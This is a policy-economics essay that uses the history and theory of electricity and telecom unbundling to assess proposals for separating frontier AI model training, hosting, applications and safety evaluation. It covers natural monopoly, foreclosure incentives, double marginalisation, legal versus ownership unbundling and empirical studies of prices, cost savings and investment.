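# Lessons from Utility Unbundling for Separating AI Development, Deployment and Evaluation

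## What unbundling means for a utility and for an AI company

Unbundling, also called vertical separation, divides a company that carries out successive stages of production into businesses that are more or less independent of each other. A company that keeps the stages together is vertically integrated. The electricity and telephone companies of most rich countries were vertically integrated for most of the twentieth century. The firm that generated the power also delivered it and billed customers, and the firm that owned the wire into the house also carried the long-distance calls. *Promoting Competition in Traditionally Regulated Industries*, a chapter of the Economic Report of the President (1996), recounts the most famous division, that of AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company. AT&T settled an antitrust case in 1982 and broke up in 1984. Seven regional companies took over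 local telephone service, which stayed regulated, and the settlement barred them from the largely unregulated long-distance market. *The Bell Doctrine*, by Joskow and Noll, examines how far the reasoning behind that breakup applies to electricity and other networks in which a regulated monopoly also owns businesses that could face competition.

Companies that build frontier models, the AI models at or near the limit of current capability, are also integrated. Typically one company trains the model, tests its safety, runs it on servers, sells access to other businesses and offers its own chatbot. Some writers on AI policy want to divide these companies or put them under rules borrowed from utilities. Whether the utility record supports these proposals depends a good deal on which activities they would separate and how completely.

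### The electricity chain and the telephone chain

Electricity supply has four stages. Power stations generate electricity. High-voltage transmission lines carry it across the country, and lower-voltage distribution lines carry it through towns and into buildings. Retailers buy power wholesale, sell it to households and firms, and need not own any wires. In a fifth activity, system operation, a control room matches supply to demand from moment to moment and decides which power stations run when a line is full. Somebody has to do this for the grid as a whole, because the route power takes depends on resistance in the lines rather than on the contract, so a sale between two companies can load the lines of a third.

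The telephone chain starts with the local lines (the "local loop") that connect homes and offices to an exchange. Long-distance lines join the exchanges. Manufacturers supply the equipment, from switches to handsets, and other firms sell services such as internet access over the lines.

Some of these stages can support competing firms and others cannot, or not cheaply. Economists call a stage a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market at lower cost than two or more. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the formal condition. If C(q) is the cost of producing an amount q, and Q is the total that the market wants, then one firm is cheapest when

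C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

for every way of dividing Q among k firms. The simplest case is a large fixed cost F plus a constant cost c for each unit. Average cost is then F/q + c, which keeps falling as output grows. Take some invented figures: wiring a town costs 10 million, and each connected home adds 100. One company serving 20,000 homes spends 12 million, or 600 a home. Two companies that each wire the whole town and win half the homes spend 22 million between them, or 1,100 a home.

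In a less obvious example from Joskow, the cost function is C = 1 + q². Average cost stops falling at an output of 1, but one firm remains cheaper than two until output reaches √2, about 1.41. At an output of 2, one firm would spend 5, while two firms would spend 4 in total. So whether a market is a natural monopoly depends on its size and on the technology of supply, and a natural monopoly can end when either changes. Power generation changed in roughly this way. The Economic Report of the President describes how smaller and more efficient gas-fuelled generators greatly reduced the advantage of size.

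The OECD's *Restructuring Public Utilities for Competition* (2001) sorts the stages by whether they can sustain competition. Transmission and local distribution of electricity usually cannot, while generation, retailing and power trading potentially can. In telephony, competition is difficult in providing a network that reaches everyone and local service to rural homes. Long-distance and mobile service are open to rivals, as are local lines to big business customers or in areas that a cable television network already serves. The OECD adds that the boundary is less clear than it appears in the table, since some activities can support only a few competitors.

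A bottleneck is a stage that rivals need but cannot afford to build themselves. If its owner also sells to final customers, it has reasons to treat rivals worse than its own sales business, and unbundling is mainly a response to that. Unbundling should separate only the bottleneck, which is often smaller than "the network". ERG (2007), a group of European telecoms regulators, called it a common misunderstanding that separation simply divides wholesale from retail. In telecoms, the separated unit should hold only the assets that competitors cannot realistically duplicate.

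### The degrees of separation

A company can be integrated, fully divided, or somewhere in between. The table lists five degrees of unbundling and, for each, what the network may still share with the businesses that sell over it.

| Degree | Staff | Data | Directors | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Shared | Shared | Shared | Pooled, but recorded by activity |
| Functional separation | Network unit has its own | Firewalls around the unit | One company board at the top | Pooled; bonuses may follow the unit's own results |
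| Legal unbundling | Separate managers; in strict versions, separate employees | Confidential customer data stays with the network company | Parent may fill seats on the network's supervisory body | Parent collects the network's dividends |
| Independent system operator | Operator has its own | Grid owner must supply what the operator needs | None shared between operator and power sellers | Grid owner keeps the return on its wires |
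| Ownership unbundling | None shared | No sensitive data shared | None shared | No common controlling owner |

Keeping separate accounts is the mildest form of unbundling. *Directive (EU) 2019/944*, the European Union's main electricity market law, requires power companies to keep a separate balance sheet and profit and loss account for transmission and for distribution, as if separate firms ran them. An auditor checks that one activity is not subsidising another, and regulators use the accounts to set the price of access. Separate accounts do little to stop a network owner from connecting rivals slowly or badly, and the OECD concluded that accounting separation promotes competition only when it supports other measures.

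Functional separation covers several distinct arrangements. BEREC (2010), the body of European telecoms regulators, set them out using a scale devised by the economist Martin Cave. At the low end, a telephone company creates a wholesale division to serve outside customers, while its retail arm still gets the same inputs internally. Next comes "virtual" separation, a pure neutrality rule under which the company must serve outsiders and its own retail arm on equal terms, without physically separating its staff. Further up, the network unit gets its own offices, brand and computer systems, and at the top of the functional range its managers earn bonuses based on the unit's results instead of the group's. Even then, the unit belongs to the same company, which decides whether to raise money for large investments such as a national fibre network. The European Union's telecoms law, *Directive (EU)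 2018/1972 Article 77* (2018), lets regulators impose functional separation only exceptionally, after ordinary access obligations have failed.

Legal unbundling makes the network a separate company, though its parent may still own it. How much this changes depends heavily on the detailed rules. For local distribution, the European Union electricity directive lets the parent approve the annual financial plan and cap the subsidiary's debt. The parent may not give instructions about daily operations, or about individual power lines that fit within the plan. The European Union also has a stricter version for transmission, which forbids the network company to share premises, IT systems or IT contractors with the rest of the group. Most of its managers must have had no job or business tie with the rest of the group for three years before they start, and none may take one for four years after they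 leave. The parent still has representatives on the supervisory body that approves long-term finances and dividends.

The British telephone network has the same mixture. BT, the former state monopoly, agreed in 2017 to turn Openreach, its local network division, into a separate company. According to the regulator's announcement, Ofcom's *BT agrees to legal separation of Openreach* (2017), Openreach would employ its 32,000 staff directly and have a board with a majority of directors independent of BT. BT would still set the overall budget, keep legal title to the network, and be able to veto the choice of chief executive if it notified Ofcom.

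An independent system operator takes control of the grid without taking ownership of it. Under the European Union directive, the operator grants access to the grid, collects the charges and plans new lines. The grid owner, which can still belong to a group that sells power, loses any say over access and investment planning. It must still finance the investments that the operator chooses and the regulator approves, or agree to let someone else finance them. This arrangement relies heavily on the operator's judgement, since the operator is not spending its own money.

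Ownership unbundling is the strictest form. Under European Union rules, no one who controls a business that generates or supplies power may control a transmission system or exercise any right over it, and vice versa. Those rights include voting, appointing board members and holding a majority of shares. The rules still seem to allow a small stake without votes or board seats, and to let one state own both sides if two separate public bodies hold them. A network operator that used to belong to an integrated group may not transfer its staff or commercially sensitive information to power sellers.

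The five degrees do not form a strict order. Pollitt (2007), in *The arguments for and against ownership unbundling of energy transmission networks*, distinguishes a legally unbundled grid company that both owns and runs the wires, as in France at the time, from a system operator that runs the wires but owns none, such as PJM in the United States. Under European law, these two are alternatives for groups that were integrated in 2009. Chile and Argentina used a hybrid in which the operator and the wire owner were both independent of power sellers. Another option was a fully independent company that owns and runs the grid, like Britain's National Grid when Pollitt wrote.

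### The AI chain

Writers on AI markets usually describe a "stack" of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) uses this stack to show where a few firms dominate. Questions about safety require dividing the model layer further, because it includes training, testing and use.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) explains that the weights encode patterns from the training data and determine how the model generates its outputs. The weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone who has it and enough computing power can run, copy or alter the model.

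Post-training turns this predictor into something useful, such as an assistant or a coding agent. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers and tasks with checkable results. The developer also teaches it which requests to refuse.

Safety evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and dangerous behaviour, such as evading instructions. This testing is part of the development process. Developers test intermediate versions as well as the finished model, and a bad result can send the model back for more post-training.

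Hosting means running the weights on servers. Most businesses reach a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one company's software sends a request to the model and receives the answer. The customer pays for use and never holds the weights. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a proprietary model can be reached only through an API, whereas model hubs let developers download a model and modify their own copy. Models whose developers publish the weights are called open-weight, though some come with conditions. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Meta, for instance, requires power users of its Llama models to sign licensing agreements.

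Applications are the part people see. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on GPT models, which OpenAI also sells separately to other companies through its API. Some firms keep data, model and application in-house, others train models mainly for outside developers to build on, and a few do one narrow job, such as supplying data or running a hub.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before any release. Employees may use the model to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. Utilities have no good equivalent. A power station uses some of its own electricity, but that electricity does not help design the next station. Internal deployment also involves no customer and no launch date, so it lacks the most natural occasions for an outside check.

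### Three separations that are easy to confuse

A proposal to "split up" an AI company could mean cutting this chain in quite different places.

One option is to separate models from applications. The developer would still train the model, host it and sell access through an API, but another company would own the chatbot or coding tool. This is close to the AT&T settlement, with the model as the local network and the applications as long-distance service. Weaker forms are also possible. Ramzanali and Rajan want a neutrality rule that would bar a model provider from unreasonably discriminating between similar users, including its own applications. That is near virtual separation on Cave's scale, well short of a breakup.

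If training were separated from all deployment, the developer would give up hosting and the API as well as the applications, and would hand the weights to one or more deployers. This still resembles splitting a network from its users, in that one business makes an input and others sell what they build with it. The resemblance is looser, though, because a transmission line stays in place and its owner can disconnect a customer, whereas copied weights are hard to take back. Post-training could fall on either side of the split, and a strict ban on deployment would have to specify whether developers may use their own models internally. A split between models and applications would not affect internal deployment.

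Separating evaluation from both training and deployment addresses a different problem, the conflict of interest that arises when a developer tests its own model and gains if it passes. Fair access is not the concern here, because rivals do not need a safety evaluation as an input to their products. Breaking off the chatbot business would not remove the conflict, because a company that only trains models still wants to sell them. An independent evaluator would also not help a start-up whose model supplier competes with it.

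The nearest utility precedents are therefore independent system operators and the reliability organisations that set and enforce technical standards, because both make decisions about a grid without profiting from what flows over it. The strict form of legal unbundling offers a smaller precedent. European Union rules give each network company under this form a compliance officer, whose appointment and dismissal need the regulator's approval. The officer has access to all relevant data, may enter the network company's offices unannounced, and must report substantial breaches to the regulator, but unlike a system operator has no power to run anything. An AI evaluator could have either kind of role, and one that can inspect a model but has no say over its release would be much closer to the compliance officer.

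## How separation changes what a network owner wants to do

A company that owns a bottleneck and also sells services over it collects an access charge when a rival serves a customer. When it serves the customer itself, it earns the margin on the sale as well. Unbundling changes which of these sums the network's managers care about, and so changes how they treat rivals, what they charge and what they build.

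### When degrading access pays

Suppose the owner earns a margin a when it sells a rival the access needed to serve one customer, and a margin m when it serves that customer itself. Suppose too that a share d of the customers who leave the rival come to the owner. If the owner makes the rival's service worse and a customer leaves, the owner loses a for certain and gains m with probability d. Degrading access therefore pays if

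d·m > a

With a = 3, m = 10 and d = 0.4, the left side is 4 and the right side is 3, so harming the rival is profitable. For every 100 customers who leave the rival, the owner loses 300 in access margin and gains 40 customers worth 400. If fewer than 30 of every 100 switched to the owner, it would lose money by harming the rival. The same comparison would apply to an AI developer that sells model access to competitors of its own chatbot, if the model is a bottleneck.

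The calculation assumes that the other 60 customers stop using the network. If some of them move to a third company that also buys access, the owner keeps its margin on them, and degrading access becomes more attractive. The prospect of a fine makes it less attractive. In this example, an expected fine of more than 1 for each lost customer would cancel the gain, but a regulator can fine the owner only for degradation it can detect and prove.

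Discrimination by a network owner is hard to detect because the owner rarely needs to refuse access outright. Höffler and Kranz (2008), in *Legal Unbundling can be a Golden Mean*, list complaints from regulators and competitors about undue delays, overcomplicated contracts and demands for unreasonably high bank guarantees. A price can also be discriminatory even when it is formally the same for everyone. Deutsche Telekom, the former German telephone monopoly, once offered a quantity rebate on a product that internet providers needed, but only its own subsidiary, T-Online, sold enough to qualify. The German regulator ruled the rebate discriminatory.

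Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, describe a case outside the utilities in which major American airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used for booking. Smaller airlines complained that they paid a high price for poor placement on the screen, which mattered because most agents did not scroll far. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board tried to impose equal access but let the airlines keep the systems. AT&T had to give up its local networks in the same year, so American authorities were using a neutrality rule in one industry and a breakup in another to address much the same problem.

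Ownership unbundling removes the network owner's motive to degrade a retailer's access. An owner with no sales business earns the same access margin, *a*, whichever retailer serves the customer. If *a* is 3 and the owner drives 100 customers away from one retailer, it loses 300 and gets back 120 from the 40 who switch to another. In general, degrading access would pay only if *d·a* > *a*, where *d* is the share of lost customers who switch to another retailer. This is impossible because *d* cannot exceed 1.

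Under legal unbundling, the motive shifts to the parent. With the same numbers, the network company loses 180. The retail company gains 40 customers and earns 7 on each after paying the access charge, for a gain of 280. The parent owns both companies, so it is ahead by 100, as it was before the legal separation. The rules therefore have to stop the parent from acting on this motive. Besides banning instructions and data sharing, they can bar the network's managers from the group's share option scheme, but it is harder to stop those managers from thinking about their next job elsewhere in the group.

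*Imperfect Legal Unbundling of Monopolistic Bottlenecks* (Höffler and Kranz, 2007) describes incomplete independence with a single number, ω. The network's managers maximise the network's profit plus ω times the retail arm's profit, so ω is 0 under perfect independence and 1 under full integration. In the example above, they would degrade access if 280ω exceeds 180, or ω is above about 0.64, so fairly weak independence rules would be enough to prevent sabotage. But if the parent dominates retailing and would gain 80 of every 100 departing customers, the network company loses only 60 while the retail company gains 560, and an ω of 0.11 is enough to make sabotage worthwhile. Legal unbundling is therefore most fragile where the old monopolist still has most of the customers, as it usually does when a market opens.

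### The one monopoly profit

The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers sceptical of much antitrust enforcement, objected to this reasoning. They argued that a chain of production yields only one monopoly profit, and that the owner of the bottleneck can take it through the access price, so the owner has no need to harm the retailers who bring it customers. In *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, Farrell and Weiser (2002) tried to give regulators a way to weigh both this argument and later criticisms of it when deciding whether to mandate open access.

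Suppose a customer will pay up to 15 for the delivered service, retailing costs 5, and carrying one more customer costs the network nothing. By selling direct, the owner earns 10, which is m in the earlier example. If it can set any price for access, it can charge 10. Competing retailers then have costs of 15 and sell at 15, and the owner earns 10 on every customer without doing any retailing. Since a now equals m, d·m can never exceed a, and sabotage is never profitable. The owner would gain from a rival that could retail for 4, because it could charge that rival 11 for access.

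The argument fails above all when a regulator sets the access price. If the regulator holds the margin on access to 3, the owner can collect the other 7 only by selling to customers itself, at a price that rivals would undercut if they had decent access. Rey and Tirole likewise argue that in regulated industries generally, price controls on the bottleneck encourage the owner to seek its profit in the competitive business, perhaps by delaying or degrading interconnection. With m = 10 and d = 0.4, sabotage is profitable at any access margin below 4, so a regulator who succeeds in making access cheap also makes neutral treatment harder to get.

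One option is to let the access price rise. The Efficient Component Pricing Rule, which Rey and Tirole include in their survey of remedies, caps it at the owner's retail price minus the owner's retailing cost. In the example, that is 15 − 5 = 10. An equally efficient rival can survive at that access price and the owner has no reason to obstruct the rival, but customers still pay 15.

The objection can also fail without any regulation. Rey and Tirole attribute vertical foreclosure to a commitment problem. Suppose customers buy q = 1 − p units at a price p, and there are no costs. A monopolist would sell 1/2 at a price of 1/2 and earn 1/4. To get this profit, the network owner might offer each of two retailers access for 1/4 of a unit, at 1/8 each. But once the first has paid, the owner and the second retailer can make more together by agreeing on 3/8 of a unit instead. The retail price then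 falls to 3/8, and the first retailer takes in only 3/32 on access for which it paid 4/32. Retailers who foresee this will not pay 1/8. If the deals are secret, the usual prediction is that each retailer sells 1/3 and the industry earns 2/9 instead of 1/4. The owner can restore the full monopoly profit by buying one retailer and cutting off the other.

A network owner may also foreclose retailers to protect the bottleneck itself. A retailer with plenty of customers may eventually find it worthwhile to build its own network, and an owner who expects this may accept a loss today to keep that retailer small.

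### The second markup

The best-known drawback of separation is double marginalisation, in which two firms with market power each add a markup to the same product. With the same demand and zero costs, an integrated monopolist charges 1/2 and earns 1/4.

If the firm is split into a network and a single retailer, the network charges the retailer w for each unit. The retailer chooses its price to maximise (p − w)(1 − p), so it charges p = (1 + w)/2 and buys (1 − w)/2 units. Knowing this, the network maximises w(1 − w)/2 and sets w = 1/2. The retail price rises to 3/4 and sales fall by half, to 1/4, because each firm raises its price without counting the sales that the other loses. The network earns 1/8 and the retailer 1/16, for a joint profit of 3/16. Customer surplus, the difference between what the service is worth to customers and what they pay, also drops, from 1/8 to 1/32.

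This happens only if both stages have market power. If many retailers compete and sell at cost, the final price equals w, and the network's markup is the only one.

Where one retailer dominates, a two-part tariff can remove the loss. The network charges its true cost per unit, which is zero here, plus a fixed fee of up to 1/4. The retailer then sets the same price of 1/2 that an integrated firm would choose. That is still the monopoly price, so the tariff removes only the harm from separation. Rey and Tirole also warn that a large enough fixed fee leaves room for only one retailer.

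A regulator could instead cap w at cost, which in this example also brings the price back to 1/2. In practice, regulators usually allow a per-unit charge somewhat above the cost of carrying one more unit so that the network can recover its fixed costs, and part of the second markup remains. Höffler and Kranz outline a scheme in which the regulator pays the network a generous amount per unit but charges retailers only the true unit cost plus a fixed fee. The generous payment encourages the network to carry as much as possible, and the lower unit charge removes the retailers' reason to sell less.

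### What the owner will build

A separated owner also ignores retail profit when it decides what to build. If an upgrade costs 5 million, brings the network 4 million in extra access revenue and raises retailers' profits by 3 million, an integrated company would build it and gain 2 million. A separated network would lose 1 million by building it, so it would not do so unless the retailers contributed. They might, but each would prefer the others to pay, and it is hard to write a contract for the use of a line that will last for decades.

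Integration can distort investment in the other direction. A cross-border power line might cost 5 million and earn 6 million in access revenue, but let in foreign generators that take 4 million of profit from an integrated owner's power stations. A separated network owner would build the line because it would gain 1 million, while an integrated owner would not because it would lose 3 million overall.

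The European Commission worried mainly about the second case when it pressed for ownership unbundling in 2007. Höffler and Kranz quote a 2007 speech by Neelie Kroes, then the European competition commissioner. Kroes said that from 2001 to 2005, three German grid operators collected over €400 million from auctioning scarce cross-border capacity and spent less than €30 million of it on new cross-border lines. These figures do not prove that integration was to blame. The operators had no legal duty to reinvest the money until 2005, and an independent owner that keeps the auction revenue also has a reason to build too little, since scarcity makes the capacity valuable. Höffler and Kranz suggest that the regulator keep the revenue and pay the operator a fixed price for each unit of capacity sold.

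### Legal or ownership unbundling?

Legal unbundling separates decisions but leaves profits with a common parent, so it might combine the benefits of integration and separation or the drawbacks of both. Economists have modelled it in several ways and disagree about which outcome is more likely.

*Legal vs Ownership Unbundling in Network Industries* (Cremer, Crémer and De Donder, 2006) models how large a network an owner will build. The network company first chooses a size l, at a cost of k per unit. Two retailers then compete, each needing one unit of network for each unit it sells, and the access charge settles at the level where they use the whole network. A bigger network lowers the charge on every unit, so the owner has a reason to keep it small.

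Each additional unit costs a retailer more to supply as it expands. The market price covers the cost of its last and most expensive unit, so it makes a profit on the cheaper ones, and this profit grows with the network. Under ownership unbundling, the network's owner ignores this profit. Under legal unbundling, as Cremer and colleagues define it, the network may not discriminate and the retail companies run themselves, but the network's owners consider the whole group's profit when choosing the network's size, so they build a larger one.

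In an invented example, suppose the retail price is 40 − l, where l is the size of the network, each unit of capacity costs k = 10, and each retailer spends x²/2 to sell x units. The best network size for society is 20. Under ownership unbundling, the owner builds 10. Under legal unbundling, which lets it own retailers, it builds 12 if it owns both and about 10.9 if it owns one. Legal unbundling does better, but most of the shortfall arises because an unregulated monopoly holds back capacity under either structure.

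A later version, *Network investment under legal and ownership unbundling* (Cremer and De Donder, 2011), assumes that legal unbundling has already stopped all discrimination. It notes that a two-part access tariff would remove the inefficiency, and that legal and ownership unbundling would give the same outcome if the network's managers also chose investment independently of the group. So legal unbundling has the advantage only if the parent keeps its influence over investment and has none over access. The European Union's rules on local distribution come fairly close to this by separating budgets from daily operations.

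Höffler and Kranz also favour legal unbundling, which they call a "golden mean", but they reverse the roles. In their 2008 model, the parent is a retailer that owns the network. A regulator sets a per-unit access price above cost but cannot prevent sabotage. The network's managers care only about the network's profit, which rises with every unit carried, so they have no reason to obstruct anyone. The parent's retail arm maximises the whole group's profit. The access charge it pays comes back to the group as a dividend, so it sets its retail price as if access cost only what the network spends to provide it. If demand is 1 − p, carriage costs the network nothing and the regulated access charge is 0.2, an independent retail monopolist would set a price of 0.6, and one that owned the network would set a price of 0.5.

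This can help customers even if the parent sells nothing. Suppose the access charge is 3, the parent's retail costs are 6 and a more efficient entrant's are 5. Under ownership unbundling, the entrant can take the whole market at 9, the lowest price the old retailer could match. Under legal unbundling, the parent offers 8 and the entrant has to match it. The entrant still gets every customer, but customers buy more at the lower price, so the parent collects more in access charges. Höffler and Kranz prove, under fairly general assumptions, that total output is never lower under legal unbundling than under integration or ownership unbundling. The result does not cover every kind of investment, and they give examples in which a legally unbundled network spends less on capacity.

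The result depends on which business gets the independent managers. If the parent keeps control of the network and legally separates the retail company, the parent can still sabotage rivals, while the retail company's managers no longer consider the network's profit. Output is then no higher than under ownership unbundling and may be lower. The United States once had such a rule, which required the regional telephone companies to put their long-distance business in a separate subsidiary. Having a system operator pay the grid owner a fixed return would also remove the benefit, because the parent would earn nothing extra from greater use of the grid.

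The golden mean also requires a regulated access price. Without one, the network can charge its parent's retail arm an enormous price, which returns to the parent as profit, and obstruct other retailers to sell more at that price. The network's managers must also be close to independent. Höffler and Kranz (2007) show that a lower ω never reduces output, but that when ω is high, ownership unbundling can produce more output than legal unbundling. They propose giving a minority stake in the network to an outside investor, who would lose money from any favour to the parent and so has a reason to watch for it. *The Costs of Moving to a Perfect World* (Lapuerta, 2007), a consultant's paper that generally supports ownership unbundling, also recommends selling a minority stake, as an alternative to a system operator with no money at risk.

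van Koten (2011), in *Legal unbundling and auctions in vertically integrated (utilities) markets*, comes to the opposite conclusion about a network with scarce capacity. A group owns a cross-border power line and a generating company that wants to use it. The line company has to auction its capacity fairly. But the group receives the auction revenue, so when its own generator pays more, the money stays in the family, and when a rival wins, a high losing bid from the generator makes the rival pay more.

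Legally separating the generator does not fix this. The parent can no longer tell the generator's manager how to bid, but it can still set the manager's bonus, as long as the bonus depends only on the generator's own results. van Koten shows that the parent can make the manager overbid with a bonus that counts revenue in full and costs at a discount. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a parent that owns the whole line and faces one rival would count costs at half. The manager then bids twice what the capacity is worth to the generator. If it is worth 40 to the generator and 60 to the rival, the generator bids 80 and wins capacity that the rival would have used better. If it is worth 25 to the generator and still 60 to the rival, the rival wins but pays 50 instead of 25.

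Averaged over all possible values, the auction price rises by 25 per cent, the rival's expected profit falls by half, and 6.25 per cent of the total gain from using the line is lost. The harm shrinks as more bidders join, and with three rivals each loses a quarter of its profit. Van Koten proposes either ownership unbundling or paying the owner a regulated return on the line instead of the auction revenue. A ban on bonuses for overbidding would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove in court that a bonus for growth was really a bonus for overbidding.

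| Model | Network company aims at | Affiliated seller aims at | Access price | Compared with ownership unbundling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and colleagues | Group profit, without discriminating | Its own profit | Whatever fills the network | Larger network, lower retail price |
| Höffler and Kranz | Its own profit | Group profit | Fixed by a regulator | Output at least as high |
| van Koten | A fair auction | A bonus that discounts costs | Set by the bids | Higher access price, capacity misused |

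Höffler and Kranz start from much the same incentive as van Koten. In both models the parent gains from access payments to the network, so its sales business competes harder than an independent company would. If the network has room and a regulator fixes the price, the sales business sells more and customers benefit. If capacity is fixed and bids set the price, it pays more for the same capacity and takes it from others who value it more. The first result can hold for an uncongested local grid, and the second for a congested cross-border connection.

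The models are difficult to check against experience. Heim, Krieger and Liebensteiner (2018), in *Unbundling, Regulation and Pricing*, found that legal unbundling lowered German local grid charges by 5 to 9 per cent. This is encouraging, but it does not test Höffler and Kranz's theory, because they assume the charge is constant.

### Conditions under which separation should help

- The owner has a strong motive to foreclose. This means that rivals cannot bypass the network, the access margin is well below the margin on a direct sale, and many of the rivals' lost customers would come to the owner.
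- The owner can degrade access in ways that a regulator would struggle to detect or prove. Where quality is easy to measure, a neutrality rule with fines may do the job at less cost.
- Retailing can support several competitors, or the access tariff can include a fixed fee that does not drive the smaller ones out.
- Someone can pay for upgrades whose benefits go mainly to retailers, through contracts or through regulated charges.
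- The savings from running the stages together, which researchers have measured for electricity, are smaller than the gains from competition. The cost of the transition counts too, and Lapuerta, who thinks that it is usually worth paying, includes the political effort and the uncertainty for investors.
- For ownership unbundling in particular, legal unbundling would have to be inadequate, either because the parent can still influence the network's managers or because the network auctions scarce capacity and the parent keeps the proceeds.

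## Electricity: prices, investment and lost savings

Between the mid-1990s and 2010, governments tried nearly every degree of separation for electricity companies. Economists have since measured how prices, costs and investment changed, and their results often conflict.

### What the laws required

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, began with a neutrality rule. Its Order 888 (1996) made utilities that own transmission lines offer access to all wholesale customers on published terms, and use the same terms for their own wholesale trades. Utilities also had to keep their grid staff apart from their power traders, a form of functional separation, but they did not have to sell any assets. Order 2000 (1999) encouraged utilities, but did not require them, to hand control of their lines to regional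 transmission organisations, which are large independent system operators. Some states let households choose a retailer and pushed utilities to sell their power stations, while others kept their integrated monopolies.

The European Union required legal unbundling of transmission by 2004 and of local distribution by 2007. Its 2009 package tightened the rules for transmission only, requiring member states to choose between ownership unbundling, an independent system operator, and an "independent transmission operator", the European name for the strict form of legal unbundling. The national regulator must certify that a company meets the chosen model's rules before the company can run a transmission grid. The regulator must take account of the European Commission's opinion before it certifies a company, and it can reopen the certification if ownership changes.

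*Vertical disintegration in the European electricity sector* (Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt, 2017) reports that ownership unbundling is the predominant model for European transmission. It is much less common in local distribution. Heim and colleagues suggest that the reason is practical, since most countries have a single transmission company, whereas Germany alone has about 880 local distributors.

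### Prices after separation

Some of the best evidence on prices comes from those German distributors. Distributors with more than 100,000 customers had to separate legally from retailing, while smaller ones could stay integrated. Only about 45 were above the threshold, and they did not all separate in the same year. Heim and colleagues could therefore compare changes in grid charges between companies that separated and those that did not, from 2005 to 2014. The 5 per cent reduction they found applies to the years before 2009, when the regulator let distributors recover more or less all their costs. The 9 per cent reduction applies to later years, when the regulator capped each distributor's revenue according to its efficiency. Legal unbundling seems to have worked better alongside stricter price control. However, retailers pay these charges to use the grid, and lower charges do not guarantee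 lower household bills.

*Ownership unbundling of natural gas transmission networks*, by Growitsch and Stronzik, directly compares legal and ownership unbundling in gas. It examines prices to final customers in 18 European Union countries over 19 years, using models that let prices adjust gradually. Legal unbundling lowered prices significantly, while ownership unbundling had no effect. This result is especially awkward for supporters of full separation because Pollitt, who supports ownership unbundling, argued that it might do more for competition in gas than in electricity, since gas markets began with fewer competitors, and might also cost less.

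International studies disagree about how unbundling affects electricity prices. Schober's *Static vs. Dynamic Impacts of Unbundling* describes one study of 19 rich countries that found no significant effect, and a second, using similar data over a longer period, that found unbundling raised prices. A third, by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, found that ownership unbundling lowered prices. The first study groups all forms of separation together, from separate accounts to a full breakup, and the second does not distinguish clearly between them, so neither provides much evidence about the effect of any particular degree of separation.

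### The savings that separation gives up

Any gain from competition has to be weighed against the loss of vertical economies, which are the savings from having one firm run two stages together. An integrated electricity company can plan a power station and its connecting line as one project, share staff and information across both, and avoid writing contracts for every contingency.

Researchers estimate these savings with a cost function, an equation that predicts a firm's costs from what it produces. Let G be the power generated and T the size of the transmission grid. In simplified form, the three kinds of company have these costs:

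- generator only: C(G, 0) = F₁ + aG + cG²
- grid only: C(0, T) = F₂ + bT + dT²
- integrated: C(G, T) = F₃ + aG + bT + cG² + dT² − eGT

Integration then saves (F₁ + F₂ − F₃) + eGT. The bracketed term is the fixed cost that two companies would duplicate, such as a second head office. The last term is the saving from coordination, which grows with the size of both businesses.

Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt estimated a quadratic function of this general kind from data on 28 large utilities in 16 European countries from 2000 to 2010. Some only generated power, some only transmitted it, and some did both. The saving from integration was about 14 per cent for an integrated utility of median size, with 5,500 kilometres of lines, and 21 per cent for one of average size, with 14,700 kilometres. The average is much higher than the median because a few utilities are huge. Savings were also larger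 where intermittent sources such as wind and solar supplied more of the power, presumably because these sources make coordination harder.

Other estimates that the same study reviews vary widely:

| Sample | Stages combined | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| 74 US utilities, 1981 | Generation and distribution | 12% |
| 147 US utilities, 1989 | Generation and distribution | 27% (median), 42% (mean) |
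| US utilities, 2000–2003 | Generation and distribution | 4.4% |
| US utilities, 2001–2008 | Generation and transmission | About 4% |
| 28 European utilities, 2000–2010 | Generation and transmission | 14% (median), 21% (mean) |

Nearly all the estimates of lost savings are positive, so separation is unlikely to be free, but the size of the loss is much less certain. The only other estimate for generation and transmission is less than a third of the European one, though its author warned against comparing the two continents, whose markets are organised differently.

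These figures also compare full integration with full separation. A company under strict legal unbundling has already given up shared offices, IT systems and much of its joint planning, so it would lose only part of the 14 per cent if its parent then had to sell the grid.

### Investment

Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt (2011), in *The Trade-off Between Static and Dynamic Efficiency in Electricity Markets*, studied investment in 16 European countries from 1998 to 2007. Ownership unbundling and forcing the incumbent to open its transmission grid to others both reduced investment. Creating a wholesale market and letting customers choose their supplier increased it. Higher prices for final customers were also followed by more investment, so a reform that cuts prices may slow construction later.

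This fits the worry that a separated network company ignores profits made elsewhere in the chain. But the data cover all investment in the industry, including power stations and local lines as well as transmission. A fall in the total could mean that a separated grid company built too few lines, or that generators stopped building unneeded power stations. A national total is also a poor measure of investment in the cross-border lines that worried the European Commission.

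Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt also cite contrary findings. A study of 21 rich countries from 1975 to 1998 found more investment in gas and electricity under stricter unbundling, but it did not distinguish legal from ownership unbundling. Another study found that ownership unbundling was associated with higher grid investment but poorer quality.

### New Zealand splits its power companies

New Zealand required local electricity distributors to separate from generation and retailing in 1998, more than a decade before the Netherlands did the same. *Ownership unbundling in electricity distribution* (Nillesen and Pollitt, 2008) gives the fullest account of what followed.

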